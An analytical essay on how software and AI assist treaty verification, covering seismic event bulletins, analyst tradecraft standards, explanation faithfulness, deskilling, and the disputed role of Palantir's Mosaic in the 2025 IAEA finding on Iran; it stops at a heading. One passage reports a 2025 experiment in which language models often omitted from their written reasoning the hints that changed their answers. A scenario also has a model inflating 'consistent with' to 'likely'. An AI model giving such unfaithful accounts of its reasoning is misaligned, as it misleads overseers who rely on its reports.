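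In *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, Graham and Le Bras describe how software picks out signals at each station and works out which signals from different stations came from the same event, such as an earthquake or a mine blast. The software issues three automatic lists of events, the last about six hours after the recordings. An analyst then reviews the last list, correcting the signals behind each event and rejecting false ones. This review is followed by a scan for events the software missed and then by other checks for quality and consistency. Events that pass go into a full bulletin, and those with strong enough evidence from at least three of the main seismic stations also go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

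Between 2000 and 2020, analysts rejected about 43 per cent of the automatic events when they compiled the full bulletin, and 50 per cent of them did not reach the reviewed bulletin. Analysts also added events that the software had missed, around 20 per cent for the full bulletin and 17 per cent for the reviewed one. Graham and Le Bras do not state whether these last two percentages are shares of the automatic list or of the finished bulletin.

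Even the automatic events that analysts keep need many corrections. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025) counted the corrections to individual signals in 2023. Analysts changed the arrival time of about 42 per cent of the signals and the wave type of about 33 per cent. They added about 21 per cent and removed about 14 per cent.

More than half of the automatic events are therefore real, compared with 4 per cent of the flags in the Torvian search. The base rate is probably the main reason for the difference. Villagrán and colleagues report 34,000 to 39,000 events in a typical year's reviewed bulletin, or about 100 a day. IDC analysts see real and false events on every shift, so they get regular practice at telling them apart, and rejecting an event is routine. Veland's analyst might work for a year without seeing a hidden data centre.

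The analysts can do this because the events they look for are common. They determine whether something happened, where and when, but not whether it was a nuclear test. Nuclear tests are extremely rare. The reviewed bulletins for 2000 to 2020 contain 666,465 events, including six announced North Korean tests, or about one in 111,000.

After the analysts finish, software does a first sort of which events could be nuclear tests, using clues such as depth. Villagrán and colleagues expect it to screen out about 32 per cent of events as natural or non-nuclear. Another 35 per cent are too small for the software to consider, and 19 per cent have too little data. The software cannot rule out the remaining 14 per cent, roughly 5,000 events a year. If analysts treated each of these as a suspected test, nearly all their suspicions would be wrong.

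The member states' technical working group has kept that figure higher than it might be by deciding not to use one available test, which compares two types of seismic wave, because it increased the risk of screening out a real explosion. The bulletin's users seem cautious too. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin but only 15 to the version from which the software has removed events.

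The organisation passes its data and bulletins to the states that signed the treaty, and those states, not the IDC, judge compliance. In October 2024 the stations detected two small events in northern Iran. Research on telling explosions from earthquakes was key to confirming that the events were natural, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. This confirmation required different evidence from that needed to check whether the events were real.

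### What NET-VISA changed

The IDC's older software groups signals by a long list of rules. A newer machine-learning program, NET-VISA, uses a probability model that includes how often events occur in each part of the world (the base rate), how likely a station is to detect an event of a given size, and how often stations report signals that are only noise. The model also allows for events in places with no history of earthquakes, since a secret test could happen anywhere. NET-VISA then searches for the set of events that best explains the signals.

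*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than the older program and located events more accurately. In January 2018 the IDC began showing its analysts NET-VISA's additional events alongside those from the existing scan. Graham and Le Bras noticed that the analysts then added proportionately more events to the full bulletin than to the reviewed one, but the two researchers wanted more years of data to confirm this.

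Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) of Geoscience Australia find that NET-VISA performs better than the older program but creates some events that do not meet the IDC's rules on how much evidence an event needs. Applying the rules reduces its performance by 5 per cent. The share of events that analysts accepted but the reviewed bulletin left out rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022, as the network gained stations.

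The rules date from an early trial of the system and were meant to limit the load on analysts and software. Their threshold was chosen for a smaller network, so some of the benefit of better detection is lost. Lowering the threshold would give the analysts more small events to check.

CTBTO (2026) reports that in 2025 the working group agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list instead of the older program's. NET-VISA had been updating its probabilities every week, and according to Shashkin, experts worried that an error in one of these updates could disrupt operations. The approved version learns from a much longer record. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes using five to ten years of data and keeping the resulting probabilities for a year or longer, which should also make the lists more consistent.

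NET-VISA is not a fully independent second opinion. It takes its signals from the same station software as the older program, so if that software misses a faint wave, neither program can use it. NET-VISA also learns from bulletins that analysts have already corrected, so it could learn to treat signals from the kinds of events they regularly overlook as noise.

### Information or assent

The IDC's analysts add information because they go back to the recordings. They can see a faint wave that the station software ignored and add it to an event or use it to build a new one. Veland's analyst would add less if she only looked at the image the detector had already scored. To add as much, she would need something the detector did not have, such as a sharper image, an electricity record or a colleague who knows the port.

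She would also have to be careful about evidence she finds only because a site was flagged. If 5 per cent of innocent firms in the region have placed an order that looks suspicious, a search of the records for all 100 innocent flagged sites will turn up about five such orders, and each would look like confirmation. The order for vacuum pumps in the mountain valley may have been such a coincidence, so she would need to know how common these orders are among unflagged firms.

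Missing evidence can be just as useful. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* criticises standard automatic lists for relying almost entirely on the stations that detected something. If a nearby station that should have detected an event recorded nothing, the event is less likely to be real. NET-VISA already includes the chance that a station misses an event. Similarly, Veland's analyst could check whether the building has the seven-megawatt supply that a data centre with 5,000 chips would need. If the supply is far too small, she can reject the flag however much the roof looks like a data centre's.

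None of this helps with sites that the detector never flagged, so analysts also have to spend some time looking elsewhere. The IDC does this routinely, and *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana, 2025) finds that scanning for missed events makes the bulletins significantly more complete. But scanning gets results quickly at the IDC because there are many missed events to find. In Torvia, a random check would almost never include the one site that matters, so analysts would do better to follow other leads, such as chip deliveries.

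An agency can also test its reviewers. During an exercise in September 2024, the IDC had an experienced team compile its own baseline bulletin. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* (Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) compares three randomly chosen reviewed bulletins from the exercise with that baseline, counting matching, missing and extra events. The comparison measures the analysts' own misses and false alarms, but it assumes the experienced team is correct, which won't always be true.

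Veland could run a similar test at home, in a region where it knows what every building is. One team would review the detector's flags, and another would examine the same buildings without seeing any flags. If the first team confirmed flags on many innocent buildings that the second team cleared, it would probably be deferring to the detector. If both teams made the same mistakes as the detector, the pictures themselves would be misleading, and Veland would need another source of evidence more than it needed careful analysts.

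## Can analysts explain a judgment that a model helped them reach?

Tests of this kind show whether a team tends to defer to its detector, but someone reviewing a single assessment needs the analyst to explain why she believes the building in the valley is an enrichment plant. A good explanation sets out the evidence, reasoning and doubts clearly enough for another person to check. If software contributed, the analyst also has to explain what in the pictures or messages led to its output.

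Researchers call an explanation of a model faithful if it describes what the model computed. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose the detector scored the building 0.72 mainly because of the colour of the ground, but the analyst's screen shows the reason as "long hall, cooling units". The building has both, and an expert would find this explanation sensible, but it is not faithful.

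### The American standards

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces US intelligence agencies' tradecraft standards partly to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on the quality of analysis, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned the law into a directive.

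ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets nine tradecraft standards for the agencies' analytic reports. Four of them matter most here:

- **Sources and methods.** Analysts should identify what a judgment rests on and describe anything that affects its quality, including its age, its completeness and possible deception.
- **Uncertainty.** They should state how likely something is and how confident they are in the basis for saying so, and explain the causes of their doubt.
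- **Evidence and assumption.** They should separate information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong.
- **Alternatives.** They should assess other plausible explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost no chance" as 1 to 5 per cent. So when the language model in the Veland story changed "consistent with" to "likely", it added a probability that the analyst had never estimated.

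The directive does not mention AI. McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote his paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, thinks its term "methodologies" is broad enough to cover AI. But he points out that analysts may not know when software helped produce the findings they rely on.

### What each kind of output offers

An analyst might have a detector's score, a heat map (colours over an image marking the parts that most affected the score) and reasons written by a language model. None of these meets all four standards without further work.

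| Standard | Detector's score | Heat map | Language model's written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and methods | Useful only with the detector's test results and a description of its training images | Marks the parts of the image that mattered, if the method is faithful | Can cite documents, which the analyst still has to open |
| Uncertainty | Ranks images, but is not usually a probability | Colours show influence on the score, not doubt | Can include words such as "likely" with no calculation behind them |
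| Evidence and assumption | Does not separate them | Points to visible evidence only | Can separate them, though the labels may be wrong |
| Alternatives | Covers only the categories in the training data | Offers none | Can list them and argue for and against each |

The score is the easiest to misuse. An analyst who sees 0.72 might write "likely", because 72 per cent falls within ODNI's range for that word. But only about 4 per cent of the flags in the search for hidden data centres were real, so the correct phrase for a flagged site would be "almost no chance". Even for flags that passed an independent analyst's check, the correct phrase would be at most "unlikely".

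Those phrases depend on an assumed base rate. Under ODNI's standards, an analyst should state that assumption and explain how the judgment would change if it were wrong.

One way to make a heat map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the detector again and record how far the score falls. Software repeats this across the whole image and colours the patches where the score fell most. Other methods trace the score back through the network's internal numbers, which is quicker but easier to get wrong. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained numbers in image networks with random ones, which destroyed what the networks had learned. The heat maps from some methods changed, as they should have, but some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have shown what the networks had learned.

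A faithful heat map can be very useful to engineers. If it coloured the pale desert around known enrichment plants, Veland's team would know that the detector had learned to rely on the terrain instead of the plants. The map is less useful to the analyst. Colour over the cooling units of the freeze-drying plant shows her where to look, but it doesn't help her distinguish a food factory from an enrichment plant, because both have cooling units.

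The Idaho network that distinguished reactors from dams and substations included an explanation feature. Elliott and colleagues say it brings "a critical level of transparency" to an opaque process, but they report no test of whether the explanations were faithful or helped anyone.

Written reasons look most like what the standards require. McMahon works out what a language-model tool would have to do to meet the standards on evidence and alternatives. He recommends an experiment but does not report testing a tool.

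His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The tool should be able to list what the team saw, such as the suspect driving through red lights and going the wrong way down a one-way street. Calling this driving "evasive" is an interpretation, so the tool should label it as one and cite a source on what counter-surveillance looks like. If a later report shows somebody else was driving, the tool should change its conclusion. It should also offer plausible alternatives, with their assumptions, and explain why each is weaker than the main judgment.

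These requirements are sensible, and an agency could test most of them by reading the output. But a tool could meet them all and still give reasons unrelated to how it reached its answer. McMahon recognises this problem elsewhere in the paper, where he recommends the explainable AI principles of the US standards institute NIST. One of these is that explanations should correctly reflect how a system produced its output.

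### Are a language model's reasons its real ones?

Researchers can test whether stated reasons are the real ones by changing the question, which reading the reasons alone cannot settle. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

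When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, and a multiple-choice exam is very different from an intelligence assessment. But the test shows that a model can produce an orderly argument that seems complete but omits what changed its answer.

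An analyst's question can contain a hint. If she asks, "What suggests that this building is a secret enrichment plant?", the model may conclude that it is one because she suggested it, and then cite cooling units and fences as its reasons. She could test for this by asking again without mentioning enrichment, and once more suggesting that the building is a food factory. If the conclusion changes with the suggestion, she should give the model's reasons little weight.

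### Do explanations make people more careful?

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it prompted analysts to check more, but the evidence for this is mostly discouraging. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 92 radiologists reading mammograms, in which heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage radiologists to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. An analyst might likewise study the coloured cooling units and miss the fruit crates by the gate.

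Changing the form of the explanation has not solved the problem. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the software was wrong. In a personnel selection study with 1,403 participants, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the information harder to use. An experiment on screening chemotherapy prescriptions tested four formats, and none made people significantly better at recognising bad advice.

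The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Differences in how easily answers can be checked probably account for much of the disagreement. A person can trace a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but an analyst has no comparable way to check whether cooling units serve centrifuges or freeze-dryers. A link to the original order for the pumps, with the buyer's name, would help her more than a paragraph on why the order looked suspicious.

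Making people think before they accept advice works better than only giving them explanations. In an experiment on replacing ingredients in meals, some of the 199 participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than participants who only received explanations. They also liked these versions less, and people tended to rate systems lower when they performed better with them. An agency that chose its software based on analysts' preferences might therefore choose the worse version.

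Deciding first also has drawbacks. Romeo and Conti review a comparison involving radiologists and cardiologists. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first were more accurate overall, but its wrong opinions misled them more. Doctors who gave their own opinion first sometimes clung to it, or came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them. Veland might still accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for the record that deciding first leaves.

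### Losing the skill to judge

An analyst who can no longer do the work unaided cannot give an independent reason for accepting the software's answer. The best-known recent evidence that relying on software can erode skill comes from medicine. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, but still did some examinations without it. Researchers reported in 2025 that the doctors had found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

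The drop is worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. The patients or workload may also have changed, and three months is too short to show whether the skill would have kept falling or recovered.

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well but had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Those who usually followed the flight closely while the automation was on seemed to keep these mental skills better.

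An analyst's work is closer to the mental tasks than to handling the controls. If she only accepts or rejects the software's flags, she may still recognise a centrifuge hall but get worse at working out what an odd building is for. New recruits could be worse off, since they might never learn to search an image without help. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of intelligence analysts, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. An agency could measure it by having the same staff analyse some images without the software every few months, which would also keep them in practice.

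Loss of skill and following wrong advice both lower accuracy, but they are different problems. In a mammogram experiment that Romeo and Conti review, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The wrong suggestions misled radiologists who still knew how to read mammograms. Because accuracy fell much further among the inexperienced, an agency that lets expertise decline will probably also have staff who are easier to mislead.

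### Human reasons are unreliable too

A model's explanation should be compared with those real analysts give, which can also be wrong or incomplete. The pilots who "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared were sincere, and nothing in their accounts would have revealed the mistake. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an article by people who build AI-based intelligence systems, adds that agencies have recorded human reasoning badly. An analyst's judgment may exist only in her head between reports, and the finished report leaves out most of the explanations she considered and her doubts about her sources.

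Under one proposal, analysts would record each judgment as structured data when they make it, including how reliable they think a source is and how much weight it deserves. Nobody could revise the entry later. The agency could then compare the entries with what happened, for instance with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave an event a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

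The method works only if analysts eventually learn whether a judgment was right, and in compliance work that may take decades. Veland could instead score smaller predictions, such as whether the new hall will be connected to a high-voltage line by June. The Cipher Brief's contributors concede that their record would make analysts' accuracy measurable but would not by itself improve it, and that they do not yet have a long track record.

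Another advantage of software is that an agency can rerun it. With the same image, settings and version of the detector, Veland should get 0.72 again. Its engineers can also erase the cooling units from the image and see whether the score drops. This test would not work on the analyst, who would remember the original image. Rerunning a language model is less likely to reproduce its answer, because these models often choose words partly at random and their makers replace them frequently. Even an exact repetition does not show that the output is correct, since a detector that relies on pale ground will make the same mistake every time.

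The Cipher Brief's contributors still leave judgment to people because they do not think a model's account of its reasoning reliably shows why it reached a conclusion. They give no evidence for this view, but Anthropic's experiment supports it. The contributors also sell systems built around recorded human judgment, so leaving judgment to people suits their business.

### Recording the software's part

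The simplest remedy is to cite the software. Federal News Network reports that in December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public, commercial and open-source information, including services powered by AI. According to Pangea Research, this revised standard contained the first citation rules for AI and covers machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. A sample citation from Babel Street, a company that sells data tools to governments, names the platform and quotes the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing.

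Recording the platform and prompt is a good start, but a reviewer cannot recreate the answer from them if the company has since changed the model. The rules for open-source material might not cover a detector running on secret satellite images.

A record of the software's contribution should stay with the information as it passes between people. NGA's label for machine-made intelligence is a first step. The Cipher Brief's contributors want every piece of information to carry a provenance record, which shows its source, the software step that brought it to the analyst's attention and each decision people made about it.

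For the building in the valley, a provenance record would contain the image, its place in the queue, the detector's version and threshold, the score of 0.72 and the analyst's opinion before she saw the score. It would keep the Torvian text of the pump order next to the translation, and note that she searched for orders only after the flag. It would also store each version of the draft, so a reviewer could find when "consistent with" became "likely" and ask who approved the change. Veland might not let Torvia see any of this.

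The record would show how Veland came to think the building was an enrichment plant, but not that it was one. It could also become too long for anyone to read, since one assessment may draw on thousands of ranked messages. A reviewer would need a short summary of the steps that changed the conclusion, preferably written by the analyst.

US law now requires some of this record-keeping. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises a provision that requires the intelligence agencies' AI policies to cover audit documentation, tools from outside companies and synthetic training data. The policies must also cover tracking the systems linked to a model when it changes. This last requirement would matter to Veland because a new detector changes which images reach the top of the queue, and therefore which messages the analyst searches for.

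Rules for analysts are less settled. McMahon proposes adding a paragraph to ODNI's directive requiring anyone who uses generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also wants one committee to imagine how agencies will use generative AI and another to work out how it could cause an intelligence failure. According to The Cipher Brief, CIA analysts are already experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-assisted findings, but questions remain open, including how much confidence to attach to them. Semafor describes the CIA's first report written without human involvement. McMahon's rule would be impossible to follow for such a report, because no analyst would have reasoned about it.

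The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, has a programme called REASON to develop software that comments on an analyst's own draft. The software would point out relevant evidence she has not used and weaknesses in her argument, and she would then decide what to change.

This order of work avoids several problems with machine-written reasons. The analyst has already committed to an argument, and she can check a comment such as "food factories also buy these pumps" without knowing how the software produced it. Someone would still have to test whether the comments improve judgments or only lengthen reports. Analysts may also assume that a draft is sound because it drew no comments, which would be an error of omission at the last stage before the assessment goes out.

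## Did an algorithm produce the 2025 noncompliance finding against Iran?

In June 2025, critics began to blame an algorithm for the IAEA's judgment on Iran, and a record of what software had contributed would have been useful. On 31 May Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, had sent the Board of Governors a report on undeclared nuclear material in Iran. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day.

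### The allegation

A week after the attack, Crooke (2025) set out the allegation in detail in *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*. Alastair Crooke, a former MI6 officer who runs the Conflicts Forum in Beirut, relied heavily on an outlet called DD Geopolitics. He claims that since 2015 the IAEA has used Palantir's Mosaic, an AI system, to search satellite images, social media and personnel records for nuclear threats. Its data supposedly shaped the May report by flagging anomalies at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, and Lavisan-Shian, a former military site in Tehran. He also says the algorithm infers "hostile intent" from indirect signs such as metadata and patterns of behaviour. If he is right, the agency gave governments an algorithm's inference about Iran's plans as evidence.

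Others made similar claims. In The Cradle, the journalist Kit Klarenberg called Mosaic a tool created by Palantir and thought it "highly probable" that bad data had triggered unjustified inspections. In PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), Mona Ali Khalil, a former senior legal officer at the UN and the IAEA, wrote more cautiously that Palantir had "apparently" played a role in the report. The claim was still circulating in March 2026, when Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) reported that Mosaic had flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025. Any such surge came too late to influence a report dated 31 May.

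These articles show that people believed the claim, but they are poor evidence that it is true. Crooke, Klarenberg and Khalil quote nobody who saw software produce any part of the report. Crooke mentions documents leaked by Iran that supposedly show Grossi sharing Mosaic's output with Israel, but he does not reproduce them. Sharing it would have been a serious breach of confidence, but would not show that the software produced the finding.

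The worry behind the allegation is reasonable and predates the war. In Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), Andreas Persbo, who then ran the London verification group Vertic, said, "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real," warning that a false assumption entered into such a system without a caveat would produce a false result.

### What Mosaic is and what Palantir supplied

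Mosaic, short for Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology, was a project to replace the safeguards department's old computer systems, and people now use the name for the resulting software. According to an IAEA press release (2018), the project began in 2015 and cost €41 million, and 150 in-house staff developed more than 20 applications. Most of these are office software for an inspectorate. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018) describes some that states use to send data to the agency securely, and others that help inspectors plan and report their visits, keep the accounts of nuclear material, and manage cameras and seals.

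One part, the Collaborative Analysis Platform, could influence a judgment much more directly. It brings together information from the IAEA's own systems and outside sources for the State Evaluation Groups, the teams that assess each country. Claude, Coyne and Calle, who worked at the IAEA, write in *Data Fusion at Scale* (2017) that it combines machine learning with "human-driven tools". Iancu, Wilson and colleagues, also IAEA staff, describe in *Detection of undeclared nuclear material and activities using the Collaborative Analysis Platform* how it was used on hundreds of millions of items to find signs of undeclared nuclear work. They report that it made analysis faster and more comprehensive by "several orders of magnitude", but their abstract gives no error rates.

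Neither the press release nor these staff summaries mention Palantir. The evidence of its involvement comes from Bloomberg, which cited IAEA documents and officials familiar with the programme. Bloomberg reported that Palantir had spent years adapting its predictive-policing software for the inspectors, and that the resulting tool was at the "analytical core" of Mosaic. The tool turned databases into maps of the ties between people, places and nuclear material. That sounds like the Collaborative Analysis Platform or part of it, though neither Bloomberg nor the staff summaries make the connection.

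The critics therefore confused a large IT project with one company's contribution to it. The clearest sign is the price Khalil gives. She writes that the IAEA contracted Palantir in 2015 for a $50 million project known as Mosaic, but $50 million is roughly what the whole project's €41 million budget was worth in 2018. Klarenberg calls Mosaic Palantir's tool, even while quoting an IAEA document that describes it as more than 20 separate software projects.

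Separating the two does not refute the allegation, however. If Bloomberg is right, Palantir supplied the most important part, which is more worrying than if it had only supplied software for booking inspectors' flights.

The claim about "hostile intent" has much weaker support. Bloomberg describes software for displaying connections, and the IAEA staff describe comparing indications of nuclear work with states' declarations. Neither task requires a program to estimate what a government intends. Crooke may have inferred that function from the software's origins in policing and counter-insurgency, but a new customer can adapt software for a different purpose.

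Some of Bloomberg's numbers also changed as others repeated them. Bloomberg reported that the software helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections, and that there had been 60 such inspections in Iran since 2016. Crooke instead writes of more than 60 suspicious sites. Inspectors can visit one site many times, and Bloomberg did not report how many of the 60 inspections would have taken place without the software.

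### What the finding rested on

The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The IAEA had found uranium particles that must have come from human activity, and Iran had not given a technically credible explanation for them. The Board also cited efforts to clean up sites before inspectors arrived.

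Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) summarise the evidence site by site in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They take a hard line on Iran and wanted the Board to refer the case to the Security Council, but the dates they give are useful here.

| Place | What the IAEA believes happened | When inspectors got in | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran made uranium neutron sources, a weapon component, for testing in 2003 | 2004 | Iran had cleared the site too thoroughly for sampling |
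| Varamin | Iran ran a small plant for the chemical conversion of uranium, which closed in 2003–04 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles |
| Marivan | Iran carried out explosive tests in 2003 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018 | 2019 | Man-made uranium particles |

The alleged activities at the first three places ended more than ten years before the Mosaic project started. Some experiments with uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory, which left material that the agency still cannot account for, also ended well before then, having taken place between 1995 and 2000. Albright's institute published satellite images of the cleared site at Lavisan-Shian, and the IAEA used them to request access in 2004, so it did not need an algorithm to notice that site either. Western intelligence services discovered Fordow,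 the other site in Crooke's account, and its existence became public in 2009.

The current investigation, however, began when Mosaic was already complete, so analysts could have used the software to decide where to look. Albright and colleagues write that questions about the four places arose when the agency evaluated its information in 2018 and 2019. The IAEA (2025) confirms that it asked Iran those questions in 2019 and then took samples at three of the places. Analysts also relied on satellite images that showed containers moving in and out of Turquzabad, and software may have helped sort those images.

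A program that ranks sites could have led inspectors to the Turquzabad warehouse, but it could not have put uranium there. Uranium particles are much harder to explain innocently than Torvia's order for vacuum pumps, and Iran had several years to explain them. Iran could still be right that the particles have an innocent source, but it would have to show this whether a person or a program had chosen the site.

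The timing of the report also has an ordinary explanation. The IAEA's report, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), records in its introduction that in November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment by spring 2025 at the latest. Crooke presents the danger from Iran as having appeared suddenly in June, but the Board had passed five resolutions on the same dispute since June 2020. Russia's foreign ministry, which Crooke quotes, blames European governments for pressing the agency to write the assessment. Whether or not that charge is fair, it concerns diplomats and does not involve an algorithm.

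The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Crooke and Klarenberg both emphasize Grossi's remark on 17 June that the agency had no evidence of a systematic effort to build one, and they treat it as a retraction, but the remark does not contradict the Board's finding. Alvira (2026) explains in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that a finding of non-compliance is not proof of a secret weapons programme, though people easily mistake it for one. She notes reports that Israel used the resolution as grounds for war. If it did, it was claiming more than the Board had found.

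A stronger criticism concerns the agency's sources. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had stolen a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and according to Albright and colleagues the IAEA has all of it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg at the time that even a small amount of false information could trigger unnecessary snap inspections. Iran's reply to the May report, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), objects to the use of unauthentic information. A forged document could mislead the agency even if analysts read it on paper, but software that linked it to other records might make it look better supported than it was.

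### Grossi's replies

Grossi rejected the allegation at a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025, describing it as an idea "floating around" that the IAEA blindly followed the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform". He said AI helped to filter and order sources such as scientific publications, while inspectors drew the conclusions. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a software-written summary that carries a warning about errors, so the exact words need checking against the video.

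He repeated the point to the broadcaster France 24 in November. *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (Iran International, 2025) quotes him as saying that "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines". *We must return to diplomacy* (Le Masurier, Falk and Schaeffner, 2025) has "conclusions" instead of "findings" in its report of the interview. The difference is small, but "conclusions" is the better word because the Board made the finding of non-compliance.

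Le Masurier and colleagues also report that Grossi denied speculation about the agency's use of "predictive programmes like Palantir's Mosaic". This wording is theirs, and it repeats the critics' confusion. The agency built Mosaic and uses it. If Grossi meant that no Palantir program predicts which states are cheating and decides their cases, his denial is consistent with the IAEA documents. But readers who know the 2018 press release could think the denial is false, and others could think the agency has no such software. In these accounts he does not explain what Palantir supplied or whether the agency still uses it. The agency was no more specific in 2018, when a spokesman told Bloomberg that its data-mining took place in "a secure environment" and within the "existing legal framework".

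Outsiders can check some of what Grossi says. The Board published its resolution and decided to make his reports public, so anyone can compare the reasons in them with the dates of the inspections and with commercial images of the cleared sites. Outsiders cannot see the files of the State Evaluation Group for Iran, which might show what the platform ranked highly in 2018, what analysts opened, and whether anybody had suspected Turquzabad before the software flagged it. They also cannot tell how often the platform's suggestions are wrong.

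His statement leaves open how much the software influenced the people who drew the conclusions. An inspector may draw every conclusion herself from documents that a program chose. The experiments on automation bias are a reason to ask about such influence, but they cannot show that it occurred in Iran's case.

### An accusation that fits any finding

Software almost certainly did not produce the finding against Iran. Inspectors collected the central physical evidence, Iran had years to answer the agency's questions, and governments asked for the report and voted on it. Software, perhaps including Palantir's, quite possibly helped the agency decide which questions to ask in 2019. Bloomberg's reporting makes that plausible, but no public document confirms it or rules it out.

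The accusation could spread even if it was false, because the inspectorate used some machine learning, its supplier had ties to American and Israeli security services, and nobody outside could read the files. Those conditions existed long before the war. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that the Non-Aligned Group, which includes Brazil and India, thought the agency's growing surveillance tools put its "integrity and credibility" at stake. People may doubt a result because of a supplier's other customers and political friends, even if its software works perfectly.

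Grossi's answer, like the accusation, would sound the same whether it was true or false. When Patriot crews confirmed the wrong targets, the US Army could also have said that people made the decisions.

Attacking the method also lets an accused government talk about Palantir instead of explaining the uranium at Varamin. Klarenberg suggests that other states under IAEA scrutiny might be wise to stop cooperating, as Iran did after the war. If they took his advice, the agency would have fewer inspectors on the ground and would depend more on satellite images and open sources, which it already uses machine learning to sort.

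The IAEA could point to particles that inspectors had collected by hand, but monitors of an AI agreement might have no comparable evidence. If Veland accused Torvia of training a forbidden model in the textile mill, its case might consist of a detector's score, a pattern in some power records and a machine-translated invoice. Torvia could call that an algorithm's opinion with little exaggeration, and Veland would have to show how people had checked each piece of evidence to give anyone else reason to believe the accusation.

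## How can machine-derived evidence of a violation be put to other states?

To convince a third government, Veland has to show it evidence that its own experts can examine. Suppose a neutral foreign ministry receives Veland's file on the building in the mountain valley. The file contains a satellite photograph, the detector's score of 0.72 and a sentence stating that an intercepted message supports the conclusion. The ministry's analysts can study the photograph, buy a newer one from a commercial company and ask a food engineer about the cooling units. The score means little to them unless they know how the detector performed in tests. They have to take the message on trust, because Veland withholds the full transcript, which might show Torvia which of its telephones Veland can hear.

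The photograph is therefore the part that other states can check, which is why governments have long relied on photographs. But experts who agree on what a photograph shows may still disagree about what it means.

### Powell's photographs

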